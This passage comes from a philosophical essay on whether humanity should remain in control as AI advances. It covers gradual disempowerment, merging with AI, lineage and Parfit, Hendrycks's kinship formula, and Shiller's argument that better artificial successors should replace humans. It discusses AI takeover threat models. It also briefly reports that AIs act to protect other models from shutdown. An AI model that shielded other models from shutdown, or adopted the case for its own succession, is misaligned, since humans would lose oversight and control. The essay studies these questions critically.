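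Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, goes further in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022). He imagines a government that puts a happiness drug in the water supply. The citizens would feel wonderful without having done anything, but he thinks well-being consists mainly in successful engagement with worthwhile pursuits. Because paid work is one of the main places where people find this engagement, he doubts that a basic income could make up for the mass loss of jobs unless art, friendship, play or religion replaced work. Many retired people manage very well without a job, which gives some grounds for hope, but most of them had already worked for forty years.

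In politics, Tasioulas values participation partly because it leads to better decisions, but also because it affirms that citizens are free and equal members of their community. He contrasts medicine with criminal justice. A cancer patient wants an accurate diagnosis, and it hardly matters whether a doctor or a machine makes it. But even if a machine would be less biased, a defendant may reasonably want to be sentenced by a fellow citizen who can understand what prison means and answer for the decision.

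He also rejects the argument that superintelligences should decide everything because they would decide better. Choices often involve several values that have no common measure, so some options are worse than others but none is the best. Teaching may be a better career for someone than surgery without being the one best career for her. Being more intelligent does not help anyone find the best option where there isn't one, and people form and express their characters by choosing. A whole civilisation might face a choice of this kind, for example between spreading quickly through space and staying small and close-knit. Being cleverer would not by itself entitle the AIs to make that choice, though humans would not be entitled to make it alone either, since the AIs would also have to live with it.

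Tasioulas was writing mainly about present-day, specialised AI and doubted that general AI would arrive in the foreseeable future, so applying his argument to a world of superintelligences stretches it. He also cites a poll that is awkward for his argument, in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI. They may have just been fed up with their politicians, but a good many people seem ready to give up some self-government. A single voter in a large country already has almost no effect on an election's result. The pro-human view objects to the collective loss in a future like Nesov's, where even all the voters together would have almost no effect.

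Another argument concerns freedom. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, think that being free means not being at anyone else's mercy. In their example, a slave has a kind master who never interferes with him. The slave does what he likes, but he is still unfree because he depends on the master staying kind. On this view, humans who ran their own lives by permission of much stronger AIs would also be unfree, however rarely the AIs stepped in. Nesov is less worried. He observes that humans obey the laws of physics in every detail without being coerced by them, and he thinks that a superintelligence could likewise shape the world while leaving people's decisions their own. But a superintelligence, unlike the laws of physics, might change its mind, and people would then have no way to appeal.

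Ordinary states can also crush any individual citizen. Republicans reply that citizens are not at the state's mercy if they control it together, through elections, courts and the threat of resistance. So people who run their own lives have a reason to want a share in collective decisions as well, because that share protects their independence. But the argument may rule out even shared authority, because voters would still be at the AIs' mercy if the AIs could overturn a human vote whenever they liked. A strict republican may have to agree with Aguirre that humans should not build such AIs. A less strict one could settle for arrangements that deterred interference, perhaps by having many AIs monitor one another.

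Chin and colleagues summarise a classification by the philosopher Adam Bales that helps to distinguish these losses. AIs dominate people if they actively exercise power over them, incapacitate people if they undermine people's power to get things worth having, and disenfranchise people if they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Nesov's humans would be disenfranchised, but not necessarily dominated or incapacitated. The kind master's slave would not be dominated in Bales's sense, because the master never exercises his power over him. Republicans would say that this definition leaves out the main thing wrong with the slave's position.

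None of these arguments shows that humans must have the final say. Someone with one vote among many can do real things and take part in governing, without necessarily being at any single person's mercy. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Chin and colleagues also discuss, argues that control is not always good. Self-control usually is, but control over other people amounts to slavery, so human command over AIs might be regrettable if they had moral status.

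### Whether people are safe when nobody needs them

So far, taking part has been valuable for its own sake or as a condition of freedom. Kulveit and colleagues add that it is also what has kept people fairly well off, so that comfort without influence would probably not last. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures shape the future. At present they broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
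2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces the work and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AIs may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying, for example, and so get laws that help them replace more.
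6. If all the systems drift together, humans may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

People could stop mattering to the economy without any AI rebelling or anyone intending it. A café customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all want to earn a living, and because she earns one too. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so people matter both as workers and as customers. Someone who loses her wages to a machine may no longer matter as either.

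States have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing troops. Even autocracies had to educate their people, which in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy within two generations. Buterin is especially worried about armies. People who were supposed to carry out orders have instead prevented nuclear wars and allowed the Berlin Wall to open. A dictator with robot soldiers could invade a neighbouring country within an hour of losing his temper.

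Ideas have always needed people to believe them and pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. It could last much longer if AIs believed it and passed it on instead. Kulveit and colleagues also note that a culture can flourish while losing influence. Many Indigenous peoples in North America now make more elaborate art and circulate it more widely than before, but remain marginal in the states around them.

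Even people who see all this coming may find it hard to refuse to go along with it, because a company that keeps slow human managers may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and young people have little reason to train for jobs they expect to vanish. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic response to the argument, acknowledges that it has no good solution to offer.

Evidence about governments that do not need their citizens is scarce, but oil states offer a partial test. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that language models process), observes that such states live on oil revenue and so have little incentive to look after their people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a great deal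 of oil money on schools, hospitals and public-sector jobs. However, citizens of both countries have very little say in who rules them, so the Gulf monarchies are a better example of people living well without political power. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained both prosperous and democratic. These few cases suggest that people should secure their political power before the new wealth arrives, and *Position* argues for passing the tax early for much the same reason.

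Being needed is not enough to keep anyone safe, either, as the treatment of slaves and battery hens shows. Nesov points out that farm animals suffer because people extract something useful from them, and he thinks that superintelligences with no use for humans would have no such motive for mistreating them. Workers and citizens have done better than hens because others needed their cooperation and they could refuse it. This refines the argument of Kulveit and colleagues but does not refute it. AI would take away the leverage people have when they can refuse to cooperate, and also one common reason for exploiting them. Whether humans gained or lost overall would depend on how much the AIs, or their owners, cared about humans for other reasons.

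*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more hopeful about ordinary politics. It proposes that AI agents operate through a kind of company called an A-corp. One objection is that A-corps would accumulate wealth and so hasten human disempowerment. The paper replies that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money, perhaps as a universal basic income, and that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In support of this reply, democracies look after many people whose labour they do not need, such as pensioners, who often do rather well. But pensioners vote in large numbers, their children care about them, and most workers hope to be pensioners one day. Few AIs will expect to become human, so most would lack that last reason to support people who don't work.

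The reply also assumes that votes will keep their present effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, and counts the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. A parliament that could neither understand nor change what its AI administrators did would be in this position. Human voters could also be outnumbered. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity. They soon become the main producers and consumers, and then the majority of the electorate. Legislators could prevent the last step by denying robots the vote, so the scenario is a warning about a particular law more than about automation in general.

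Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He complains that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. In these accounts every feedback makes matters worse, whereas in history people have repeatedly resisted new technology or redirected it. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also act on what they expect. Customers who think a bank is about to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and a public that expects AI to take over may revolt long before it could. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

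This is a good objection to treating the slide as inevitable, but it offers limited reassurance, because Jedlička expects major social conflict and leaves its outcome open. Strikes, boycotts and mutinies work because someone needs the workers, customers or soldiers, so people who wait until AI has replaced all three will have lost their most effective ways to resist. Much therefore depends on whether people object early enough, and gradual changes are easy to tolerate for another year.

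A defender of Nesov's future could answer that humans would not need bargaining power if AIs had a stable concern for their welfare. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the harm comes from competition among companies and governments that each use their AIs as intended, so making each AI faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. A single superintelligence that cared directly about everyone might avoid this problem. The case for human influence as a safeguard would then be much weaker, and the pro-human view would have to rest on the value of participation and freedom. But nobody knows how to build such an AI, so for now the safeguard still matters.

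### Keeping up by merging

If humans lose their influence because machines outperform them, one remedy is to become more like the machines. Buterin came to this remedy after rejecting the main alternatives. He fears that a single global body for building superintelligence would turn into a world government, and few people seem to trust such a body. In each of nine informal polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly by a company, government or international body. The other common proposal is to have many AIs balance one another. Buterin thinks the balance would probably fail, and that even if it held, humans would still be the AIs' pets.

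Buterin would start with tools that keep a person involved throughout, such as a drawing program in which artist and AI revise a picture together. Brain-computer interfaces would come next and cut the delay between person and computer from seconds to milliseconds. After that he imagines biological improvements to the brain, and eventually uploads, which are working copies of particular human minds run on computers. He argues that someone will eventually build superintelligence unless a world government stops every small group that tries, and that no one using tools by hand could keep up with a mind a thousand times faster. He also thinks merging with AI would be safer, because human judgement would enter at every step and people would have less reason to leave the planning to a machine.

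Buterin admits that these steps would be irreversible and could favour the powerful, and that devices able to read and write to people's minds are dangerous, so he wants an open-source movement to lead the work. Open code would let outsiders look for hidden functions, but people who could not afford an implant or did not want one would still fall behind both the AIs and the people who had merged with them.

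Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that humans and AIs will not merge by default. People have never merged with their tools, and the reason is not that they can't. A surgeon could implant a sword in someone's arm tomorrow, but it would be a terrible idea. A calculator in the head would not be much better than a calculator in the hand, and going further would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it would be unclear in what sense it was still the same person's. (People with pacemakers and cochlear implants may feel that he overstates the first point.)

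Alexander's main argument comes from chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For about ten years afterwards, Alexander writes, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but today the human adds nothing. He expects the same of thinking in general. He thinks there may be a period when a human-AI combination outperforms either alone, but that it will end before anyone can merge with AI. A few eccentric rich people may then merge anyway, and be "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else".

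Chess is a special case because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A grandmaster may have nothing to add to a program's choice of move, but he can't learn from any program whether to spend his life on chess. Much of what people would contribute to a shared future is judgement about questions like this, which on Tasioulas's view may have no uniquely right answer for a more capable AI to find. So the chess argument shows that the human part of a merged mind would be a handicap wherever speed and skill decided the outcome, but it does not show that human judgement would be worthless in such a mind.

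Buterin himself relies on this kind of competition when he argues that *Star Trek* could not last. If a civilisation with human captains loses to one without them, a mind with a slow human component should lose to one without it, unless the component also gets much faster. In the growth example, if merging raised human growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, the human share of income after twenty years would be 3.4 per cent instead of 0.8. Even with growth of 25 per cent a year, the share would be down to 31 per cent and still falling. People would have to match or nearly match the AIs' growth for as long as the competition went on.

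Uploads have the best chance of keeping up with AIs, because they could run much faster than a brain and be copied as easily as an AI. But a mind designed from scratch for speed would probably still outperform one modelled on a human brain, so uploads would be under pressure to keep editing themselves, and they might not remain human. Merging might work better if laws or treaties limited how fast the unmerged AIs could grow, but much of the benefit would then come from the limits, which would also help people who had never merged.

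## What would count as humanity continuing

An upload who had spent a thousand years editing herself to keep pace with AIs might remember being human and have little else in common with anyone alive today. The pro-human view asks that humanity take part in the future, so its supporters need some way of deciding whether she would count. The natural place to look is her lineage, the chain of descent, biological, psychological or cultural, that links later beings to present humans. (Why anyone should care about lineage is a further matter.)

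### Four kinds of lineage

People who argue about humanity's successors rely on at least four criteria, and often slide from one to another:

- **Biological descent:** the successors are the children of humans, or their children's children.
- **Continuity of individual minds:** particular people live on in the successors, with their memories and characters.
- **Inheritance of values and culture:** the successors care about what humans cared about and carry on what they started.
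- **Being made by humans:** the successors exist because people built them.

Biological descent works as a test of whether humanity continues in the case of ordinary children. A girl who rejects her parents' religion, politics and taste in music is still their daughter. But the test sets no limit on how far descendants can change. Ours would pass it even if they lost their intelligence over a few million years and ended up living like moles. The test also excludes a perfect upload of your best friend.

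One view is that humanity continues if individual minds do. This view correctly implies that a friend who was uploaded would continue, since the upload would have her memories, her plans and her sense of humour. But the continuity of individual minds can't be what has kept humanity going so far, because humanity has lasted for roughly 300,000 years and nobody's mind has lasted for much more than 120.

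The view that humanity continues through inherited values and culture explains why an adopted child belongs to her family as fully as any other child. It has trouble with a case in which a disaster destroys every book and kills every adult but spares the infants. They would grow up without our culture and invent their own languages and religions, but they would be as human as we are.

People might feel some kinship with a machine civilisation that began in a Californian laboratory, and none with an identical one that aliens had built, partly because humans made the first. Sutton's comparison of AIs to children seems to draw on this kinship. But an unconscious machine that turned the galaxy into paperclips would be just as much a human product as the wisest and kindest AI.

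### Five possible heirs

The table applies these criteria to five kinds of successor.

| Successor | Biological descent | Individual minds | Values and culture | Made by humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited descendants | Yes | No more than in any children | Probably | Partly |
| Uploads | No | Yes, if the copies are good | Yes, at first | Yes |
| Human-machine hybrids | Yes, for the human part | Yes, at first | Yes, at first | Partly |
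| AIs raised as heirs | No | No | Yes, if the upbringing works | Yes |
| A model trained on human text | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |

The last column hardly separates the candidates at all, which is a good reason to give it little weight.

Gene-edited descendants are the easiest case. A child whose parents removed a gene for a disease before she was born still has a family, goes to school and picks up her parents' habits. Doubts arise only if the edits pile up over many generations.

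Uploads, or emulations of human minds, are a harder case. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, ask whether humanity would be extinct if emulations were still running but no biological humans remained. They leave the question open because they suspect that the answer makes little difference to most current work on preventing extinction. That seems right for research on how to switch an AI off safely, for example. But they also argue that humans could not survive most possible future states of the Earth, and emulations might survive many of them. If an AI made the air unbreathable but kept the data centres running, it would matter a great deal whether uploads counted as human.

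Critch and Krueger mention two versions of this future. Moravec imagined people replacing themselves with digital copies of their own minds. In a 2016 book, the economist Robin Hanson imagined an economy in which emulations do most of the work, after others have modified them and selected the best workers. This selection makes Hanson's version much more doubtful as a continuation of humanity. Suppose a firm copies its best lawyer a million times, then makes further copies only of those who work sixteen hours a day without complaining. After enough rounds, the firm's workers would all descend from one woman but would not be much like her. Billions of other people would have no surviving copies, because no employer wanted to copy them.

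Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is an influential advocate of hybrids. In a 2017 blog post called "The Merge", he wrote that humans will be the first species to design their own descendants. They can either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer) and then fade away, or merge with it. By a merge he meant anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot, though he has also said he would love to have his brain uploaded. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that a complete merge would turn humans into members of the AIs' species, so even Altman's best case ends with the extinction of ours. According to The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, uploads would never age and could swap memories and personality traits so easily that they would become a single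 hive mind.

Both essays are right that *Homo sapiens* would be gone. But a woman who came through the merge with her memories, friends and opinions might not much mind that she no longer belonged to the species. The hive mind is a more serious worry, because if everyone's memories ran together, possibly no person would survive, even if every memory did.

AIs raised as heirs would have no human ancestors or human memories of their own, so they could inherit only values and culture. Passing these on is much easier for human parents, because babies are born ready to love the people who look after them. An AI's designers would have to supply that readiness as well as the upbringing.

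### Whether the human spirit survives in training data

A model trained on human text is the weakest of the five candidates, unless the human spirit can somehow live on in what the model has learned. Libraries also contain a great deal of human text, and nobody would say that humanity had survived if only libraries were left. Unlike a library, a language model can write new poems and answer questions about old ones, but several other things would also have to be true for the human spirit to live on in it.

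For humanity to continue through an AI model trained on its writing, that writing would have to capture most of what matters in human life. It captures some of it very well, but people have never written down much of what they know about calming a baby or being good company, and most people who ever lived left no writing. The model would also have to share human values, not just know about them. A historian can understand the Crusades without wanting to join one, and a model that has read widely can imitate a saint or a murderer equally well. Whatever values the model adopted would have to last through later training, and then through generations of models that learned mainly from other models. If "spirit" means something lived and felt, the model would also have to be conscious.

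All of this is possible, but training data alone would not be enough. A company could train a model on every sentence ever written and still meet none of the conditions, except perhaps the one about writing. Even if all the conditions held, the model would have inherited a culture, but no individual person would have survived in it.

### From a person to a species

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked similar questions about individuals in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a machine that records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body, and builds an exact copy on Mars out of new matter. The copy remembers pressing the button that started the machine, and even has the same shaving cut on his lip. Later, a new scanner leaves the original alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He talks by video to his copy, who promises to look after his wife and children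 and finish the book he is writing. The two men are clearly different people, and the promises console the dying man only a little. Parfit nevertheless claims that being destroyed and copied is "about as good as ordinary survival".

Parfit argues for this by imagining a person who divides into two. Each resulting person is linked to the original by memory and character, just as you are linked to yourself tomorrow. Since they are two people, they can't both be identical to the original. Yet the original seems to have lost nothing that ordinary survival would have preserved, so Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters.

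What matters instead is a psychological relation with two parts, which Parfit (1973) had already distinguished in *Later selves and moral principles*. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait, and it comes in degrees. Continuity is a chain of such links. An old man who has forgotten a day in his childhood is still continuous with the boy if, on every day in between, he remembered the day before. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) summarises the relation as one that can have any cause, while the lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* require "the right kind of cause". An upload made by scanning a brain would satisfy the looser version but might fail the stricter one.

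Parfit thought that a person survives in much the way a nation does. It may be unclear whether the English nation survived the Norman Conquest, but once we know what happened to the people and the political system, there is nothing left to find out. Something similar is plausible for a species. If we knew exactly how the self-editing upload was descended from us, what she remembered and what she cared about, there would probably be no further fact about whether she was *really* human. We would still have to decide how much the surviving links mattered.

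The reassuring part of Parfit's view is much harder to apply to AI heirs. His copy on Mars has one particular man's memories, so the man who presses the button on Earth seems to wake up there. Nobody would seem to wake up elsewhere if humanity were replaced by AIs that had merely learned about people. Parfit's argument therefore supports good uploads but gives very little support to the idea that humanity would continue through AI heirs. Humans who were dying out while their AI heirs promised to carry on their work would be rather like the man with the damaged heart, except that the AIs would not remember having been any of them.

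A version of the relation can also hold between whole generations. Each generation remembers the history of the one before, finishes projects its predecessors began and keeps some of their values. Humanity has always continued in this way, since everybody dies, and an AI civilisation could in principle be as closely linked to us as our great-grandchildren will be. That would preserve much of what people have built together. But just as having grandchildren does not compensate a man for being murdered, this continuity would not compensate anyone the AIs had pushed aside.

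### Putting a number on kinship

The AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has tried to turn Parfit's idea of degrees into a formula. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, starts from an agent's "pattern", meaning roughly the memories, values, relationships and projects that make it who it is. The agent should judge an outcome by adding up the wellbeing *w* of every being, weighted by that being's connectedness *c* to the pattern:

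S = Σ *c* · *w*

An egoist sets *c* at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else, and a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks wants something in between, so that a parent may put her own child ahead of two strangers and still care about the strangers. He also applies the formula to whole communities, which have patterns of shared history, law and trust.

To calculate *c*, he pictures the pattern as a mosaic of tiles of information. All the beings that carry a tile divide the credit for it equally. If the tiles are independent of one another, then

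*c* = (1/*H*) Σ *H*(X)/*n*(X)

where *H*(X) is the amount of information in tile X, *n*(X) is the number of beings that carry it, and *H* is the total for the whole pattern. The sum covers the tiles that the being shares with the pattern. A secret that only one friend knows counts in full, while the ability to speak English counts for almost nothing. So a model trained on everybody's text and serving everybody in the same way is closely related to nobody, and Hendrycks calls it a "moral stranger with immense power".

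Hendrycks would prefer AIs to build up years of private history with particular people, so that an AI that harmed those people would lose part of itself. He would not give AIs much autonomy until society had absorbed them in this way. This is a fairly detailed plan for raising AIs as heirs, but shared history does not always produce affection, as a jailer and a prisoner may show after twenty years together. He also cites evidence that AIs favour systems with traits like their own and act to protect other models from being shut down. If this is an early form of concern for their own kind, that concern may not extend to humans.

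Hendrycks argues that his formula rules out replacing a flourishing society with trillions of barely happy AIs, because the AIs would all share the same small amount of credit. But the proof depends on the AIs being barely happy. Suppose half of a community's pattern is generic, the other half exists only in its members, and everyone has a wellbeing of 1, so the total is also 1. If AIs carrying only the generic half replace everybody, the unique half disappears, and the AIs get all the credit for the generic half because no humans are left to share it. The total is then half of the AIs' wellbeing, so the formula counts the replacement as an improvement if the AIs are more than twice as happy as the humans were.

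If only 1 per cent of the pattern were generic, the AIs would have to be more than 100 times as happy. Hendrycks himself, though, imagines an AI with pleasures thousands of times more intense than ours. He could reply that such an alien creature would share nothing with us and so count for nothing, and he also offers a variant that gives extra protection to irreplaceable people. But the basic formula only makes replacement harder to justify and still permits it if the AIs are happy enough.

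### Losing one per cent at a time

Suppose that each generation keeps 99 per cent of the traits of the one before. After *n* generations, the remaining share of the original traits is 0.99^*n*. It falls to half after 69 generations, to about 37 per cent after 100, and to less than 1 per cent after 500. At 25 years per generation, 500 generations take 12,500 years. Uploads that revised themselves to the same degree once a month would go through 500 revisions in under 42 years.

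No generation in this sequence is very different from its parents. In Parfit's terms, there is unbroken continuity between the first generation and the last, but almost no connectedness. The calculation assumes that every trait is equally likely to be lost and that none ever returns. If people permanently protected a fifth of the traits, and the others changed just fast enough to keep the first generation's loss at 1 per cent, about 43 per cent would remain after 100 generations and 20 per cent after 500. The choice of which fifth to protect would then matter a great deal, because descendants who kept kindness and humour but lost their toes would seem much closer to us than descendants who did the opposite.

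Now suppose a laboratory could build the five-hundredth generation this year, and these beings replaced us at once. The endpoint would be the same, but most people would find the sudden version far worse.

They have some good reasons. In the slow version nobody has to die early or give up a home, and every generation gets to live out its life. Parents can refuse a change that they dislike, and if an edit turns out badly, their children can undo it. The way in which something changes can also affect whether it survives. Parfit notes that a caterpillar lives on as a butterfly, but an artist who paints over his self-portrait to make a portrait of his father has destroyed the first picture, even though the two pictures are more alike than the two insects. A wooden ship can stay the same ship through fifty years of repairs until none of the original timber is left. (The repairers do keep building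 a ship, however, while humanity's repairers would be changing the design.)

Hendrycks's formula can measure part of the difference. Suppose connectedness is the share of traits kept, and we count 500 generations, starting with our own, all equally large and equally happy. The slow version scores about 99, because the early generations are still much like us, while the sudden version scores about 4. To match the slow version's score, the successors in the sudden version would have to be about 30 times as happy as everyone in the slow one.

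On the other side, nobody in the slow version agrees to the whole change. Each generation agrees to only 1 per cent, and the first might be horrified by the total. The chance of reversal also shrinks, because by the three-hundredth generation people have lost 95 per cent of the original traits and may see no reason to want them back. Children can't consent to the traits their parents choose for them. The parents' choices can also be less free than they look, because if employers hire only enhanced people, parents who would have preferred an ordinary child may feel they have to enhance theirs.

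Whether a change is slow or sudden is a separate question from whether people choose it. A generation of humans could in principle decide unanimously to have no children and leave everything to AIs, which would be sudden but fully chosen. Competition could also push people through 500 small changes that hardly anybody wanted. The unanimous handover seems less of a wrong to the people involved, even if it is a greater loss. So the moral advantage of the slow route comes mostly from consent and from the lives people get to live along the way. Slowness gives people time to notice what is happening and object, but it doesn't improve the endpoint. If the last generation turned out to be unconscious, the slow route would only have delayed the disaster.

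People who wanted a slow change to be a real choice could compare each generation with the first as well as with its parents. If they reviewed the change every ten generations, voters would see a loss of nearly 10 per cent each time and a total loss that was much harder to ignore. It would also help if some people had stayed as they were, since the others could then meet them and see what they had given up.

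## The argument that better successors may replace us

Some successionists care how good future lives are but not whose lives they are, so they think a civilisation with no link to us could be a fine replacement. The philosopher Derek Shiller makes a careful case for this view in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He claims that once people can build artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours, humanity should let itself die out and leave its resources to them. He rules out force, and nobody would have to die early. People would have fewer children in each generation, or a final generation would have none.

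His argument can be set out in five premises, each of which has its critics.

| | Premise | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A good life is equally valuable whoever lives it and whatever they are made of. | Nothing may be valuable from no particular standpoint, as Bernard Williams thought. |
| 2 | People will be able to build artificial beings whose lives are much better than human ones. | The beings might feel nothing, and we might have no way to find out. |
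| 3 | Resources are limited, and artificial beings would turn them into good lives more efficiently. | There may be room for both, since humans could live well on a small share. |
| 4 | We should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this costs us comparatively little, even if it changes who will exist. | Failing to create someone wrongs nobody. |
| 5 | Humanity could die out at a small cost to the people alive at the time. | Many people want children and grandchildren more than almost anything else, and people have a right not to be pushed aside. |

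If all five are true, it seems to follow that humanity should make way for its successors. Shiller takes the second premise for granted, assuming that designers will be able to give artificial minds any morally important trait that natural ones have and leave out the defects. Evolution shaped humans to survive rather than to be happy, so we age, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly. Shiller doesn't list the first premise, but he relies on it when he says it is morally irrelevant that our successors would be made of silicon.

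### From not harming the future to improving it

Most of the philosophical argument is for the fourth premise. It starts from the widely accepted claim that we should not make ourselves slightly richer by burning so much fuel that people two centuries from now have much worse lives. Yet a change in energy policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who exists. The people in the hotter world would never have been born under the cleaner policy. If their lives are worth living, the pollution has not made any of them worse off. Polluting still seems wrong, and the natural explanation is that we chose a worse set of lives over a better one. Shiller thinks that anyone who accepts this explanation should also accept that we have a reason to choose an even better set when we can.

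One could object that we must not make the future worse than its present course but need not make it better. He answers that the future has no course apart from what we decide to do. He also points out that nearly every large policy will harm somebody in the distant future, so if future benefits did not count, we would have to reject nearly all such policies. This is true, but benefits can excuse harms even if we have no duty to seek benefits. A surgeon may cut a patient open because the operation will help him, but she does not have to look for more people to operate on.

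The premise also resembles the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Savulescu had medical choices in mind, such as choosing among a couple's own embryos. Suppose a fertility clinic told a couple that a stranger's embryo would probably have a happier life than any of theirs. Few people would think the couple ought to choose it. Shiller could attribute this reaction to bias, since he thinks attachment to our own species can bias us, as attachment to our sex or race can. But he also grants that people may have a right to choose what kind of children to have, and he leaves open whether humanity would do anything wrong by staying. He claims only that making way would be the "good and decent thing".

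### What dying out would cost

The fifth premise is more plausible than it sounds, at least if humanity dies out gradually. If couples had one child on average, each generation would be half the size of the one before. A generation of 8 billion would have about 8 million descendants after ten generations and fewer than ten after thirty generations, or about 750 years. Until very near the end, most people who wanted a child could have one. Shiller adds that the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have the company of their artificial descendants.

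However, everybody would have to join in. If one village in a thousand went on having large families, humanity would survive, and nobody could prevent this without the force that he rules out. He could accept that. To the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, he replies that a token number could remain in small communities while most resources still went to artificial beings. The dispute with the pro-human view is then less about whether humans exist than about whether they influence what happens. Villages that other minds keep for variety might be very pleasant, but the villagers would have about as little influence as Butler's horse.

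Shiller's main reply about diversity is that designed creatures could be much more varied than humans, who all have roughly the same body and want roughly the same things. That may be so, but people don't usually want to replace a thing just because something more varied or better is available. An essay on LessWrong, *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, imagines an improved forest with handholds on the trees, mushrooms that light the paths, no mosquitoes, and bears that never attack anyone. Its author would love such a forest but would not want it to replace all the others. Shiller thinks it is ad hoc to treat naturalness as a chief virtue when machines threaten to do better than us. But people preferred old forests long before that preference could be used to argue against machines.

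Another objection is that struggle and imperfection make human lives better. If so, designers could build the right imperfections into our successors. They could even make creatures who look for love and usually fail to find it, if heartbreak turned out to be good for them. Humans are very unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery already, so this seems a good reply.

He is less convincing when he considers improving humans instead of replacing them. He expects it to be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that evolution did not make easy to repair, and he notes that even perfect humans would need food and land. But uploads would have human memories and characters without needing farms. If uploads could live as well and as cheaply as newly designed minds, the shortage of resources would give no reason to leave human minds behind. Many people in Silicon Valley would prefer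 something like this. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many of those who want posthumans to take over reject AI successionism, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. (Torres considers them in favour of human extinction all the same.)

### Whether the successors' lives would be worth anything

If the successors felt nothing, replacing humanity with them would leave no good lives in the world. Shiller sketches a reason to expect that they would feel something. Engineers already copy some of what neurons do in artificial networks. If they could copy all of it, they could build creatures that behave as we do because of similar processes. Similar behaviour produced by similar processes is also our reason for thinking that animals have experiences. But Shiller calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever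 know whether an artificial mind had been created.

This reasoning works best for a machine that closely resembles a human brain. But the successors are supposed to be better than humans because they are different, with no ageing, no cruelty and no need for food. A machine less like the brain may be cheaper to run and, if it is conscious, happier, but our evidence that it is conscious is weaker.

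Scott Alexander lists in Astral Codex Ten what he hopes successionists are thinking about, starting with consciousness. If we are lucky, he writes, it is a basic feature of information processing, and anything clever enough to outcompete us will have it. If we are unlucky, only a few of the useful ways of processing information produce it. Human consciousness seems closely related to brain waves, and present AIs have nothing like them. Competition will not ensure that our successors are conscious, because a machine can win a market or a war without feeling anything.

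He would also be more willing to accept successors who were clearly distinct individuals. This looks achievable, since millions of copies of a model such as GPT, which powers ChatGPT, already run at the same time. But a large group of cooperating copies might be more like a single hive mind than a nation. It is not obvious that a single happy mind would be worth less than many, but it would lack much of what people value in life, such as friendship, rivalry and forgiving others.

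Next on the list are art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these come with almost any goal, since even a machine that only wants paperclips has reason to study physics. Others may not. Alexander suspects that music is a by-product of the way human brains happen to work, and that a good deal of art comes from the wish to impress other people. An AI that engineers had ruthlessly optimised for one task might have neither. This condition looks more parochial than the others, because a contented mind that cared nothing for music would still be contented. But he does not ask for human art. He would accept art as far beyond us as *Ulysses* is beyond a caveman. (He would also be much readier to accept successors who did not take over by force, which is a matter of rights.)

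Alexander concludes that AIs he would happily leave the future to will not appear by default. He thinks that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust with decisions about humanity's fate. If he is right, a sensible successionist and a pro-human researcher would want to do much of the same research for now.

### Whether AIs would care about anyone's welfare

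Whether the successors are conscious does not settle what they would do with the universe. A machine that felt nothing could fill the galaxy with happy creatures because its builders had told it to, and a conscious machine could fill it with paperclips. What the successors choose to build probably matters more for the long-term future than what they are like themselves.

Nate Soares says he would count it as a win if strange artificial or alien minds filled the future and had kinds of fun he could hardly understand, though people sometimes assume he cares only about humans. He hopes that people will one day build sentient machines and explore the galaxies with them as friends. He opposes the present race to build superintelligence because he expects it to produce a future with nobody in it to have fun.

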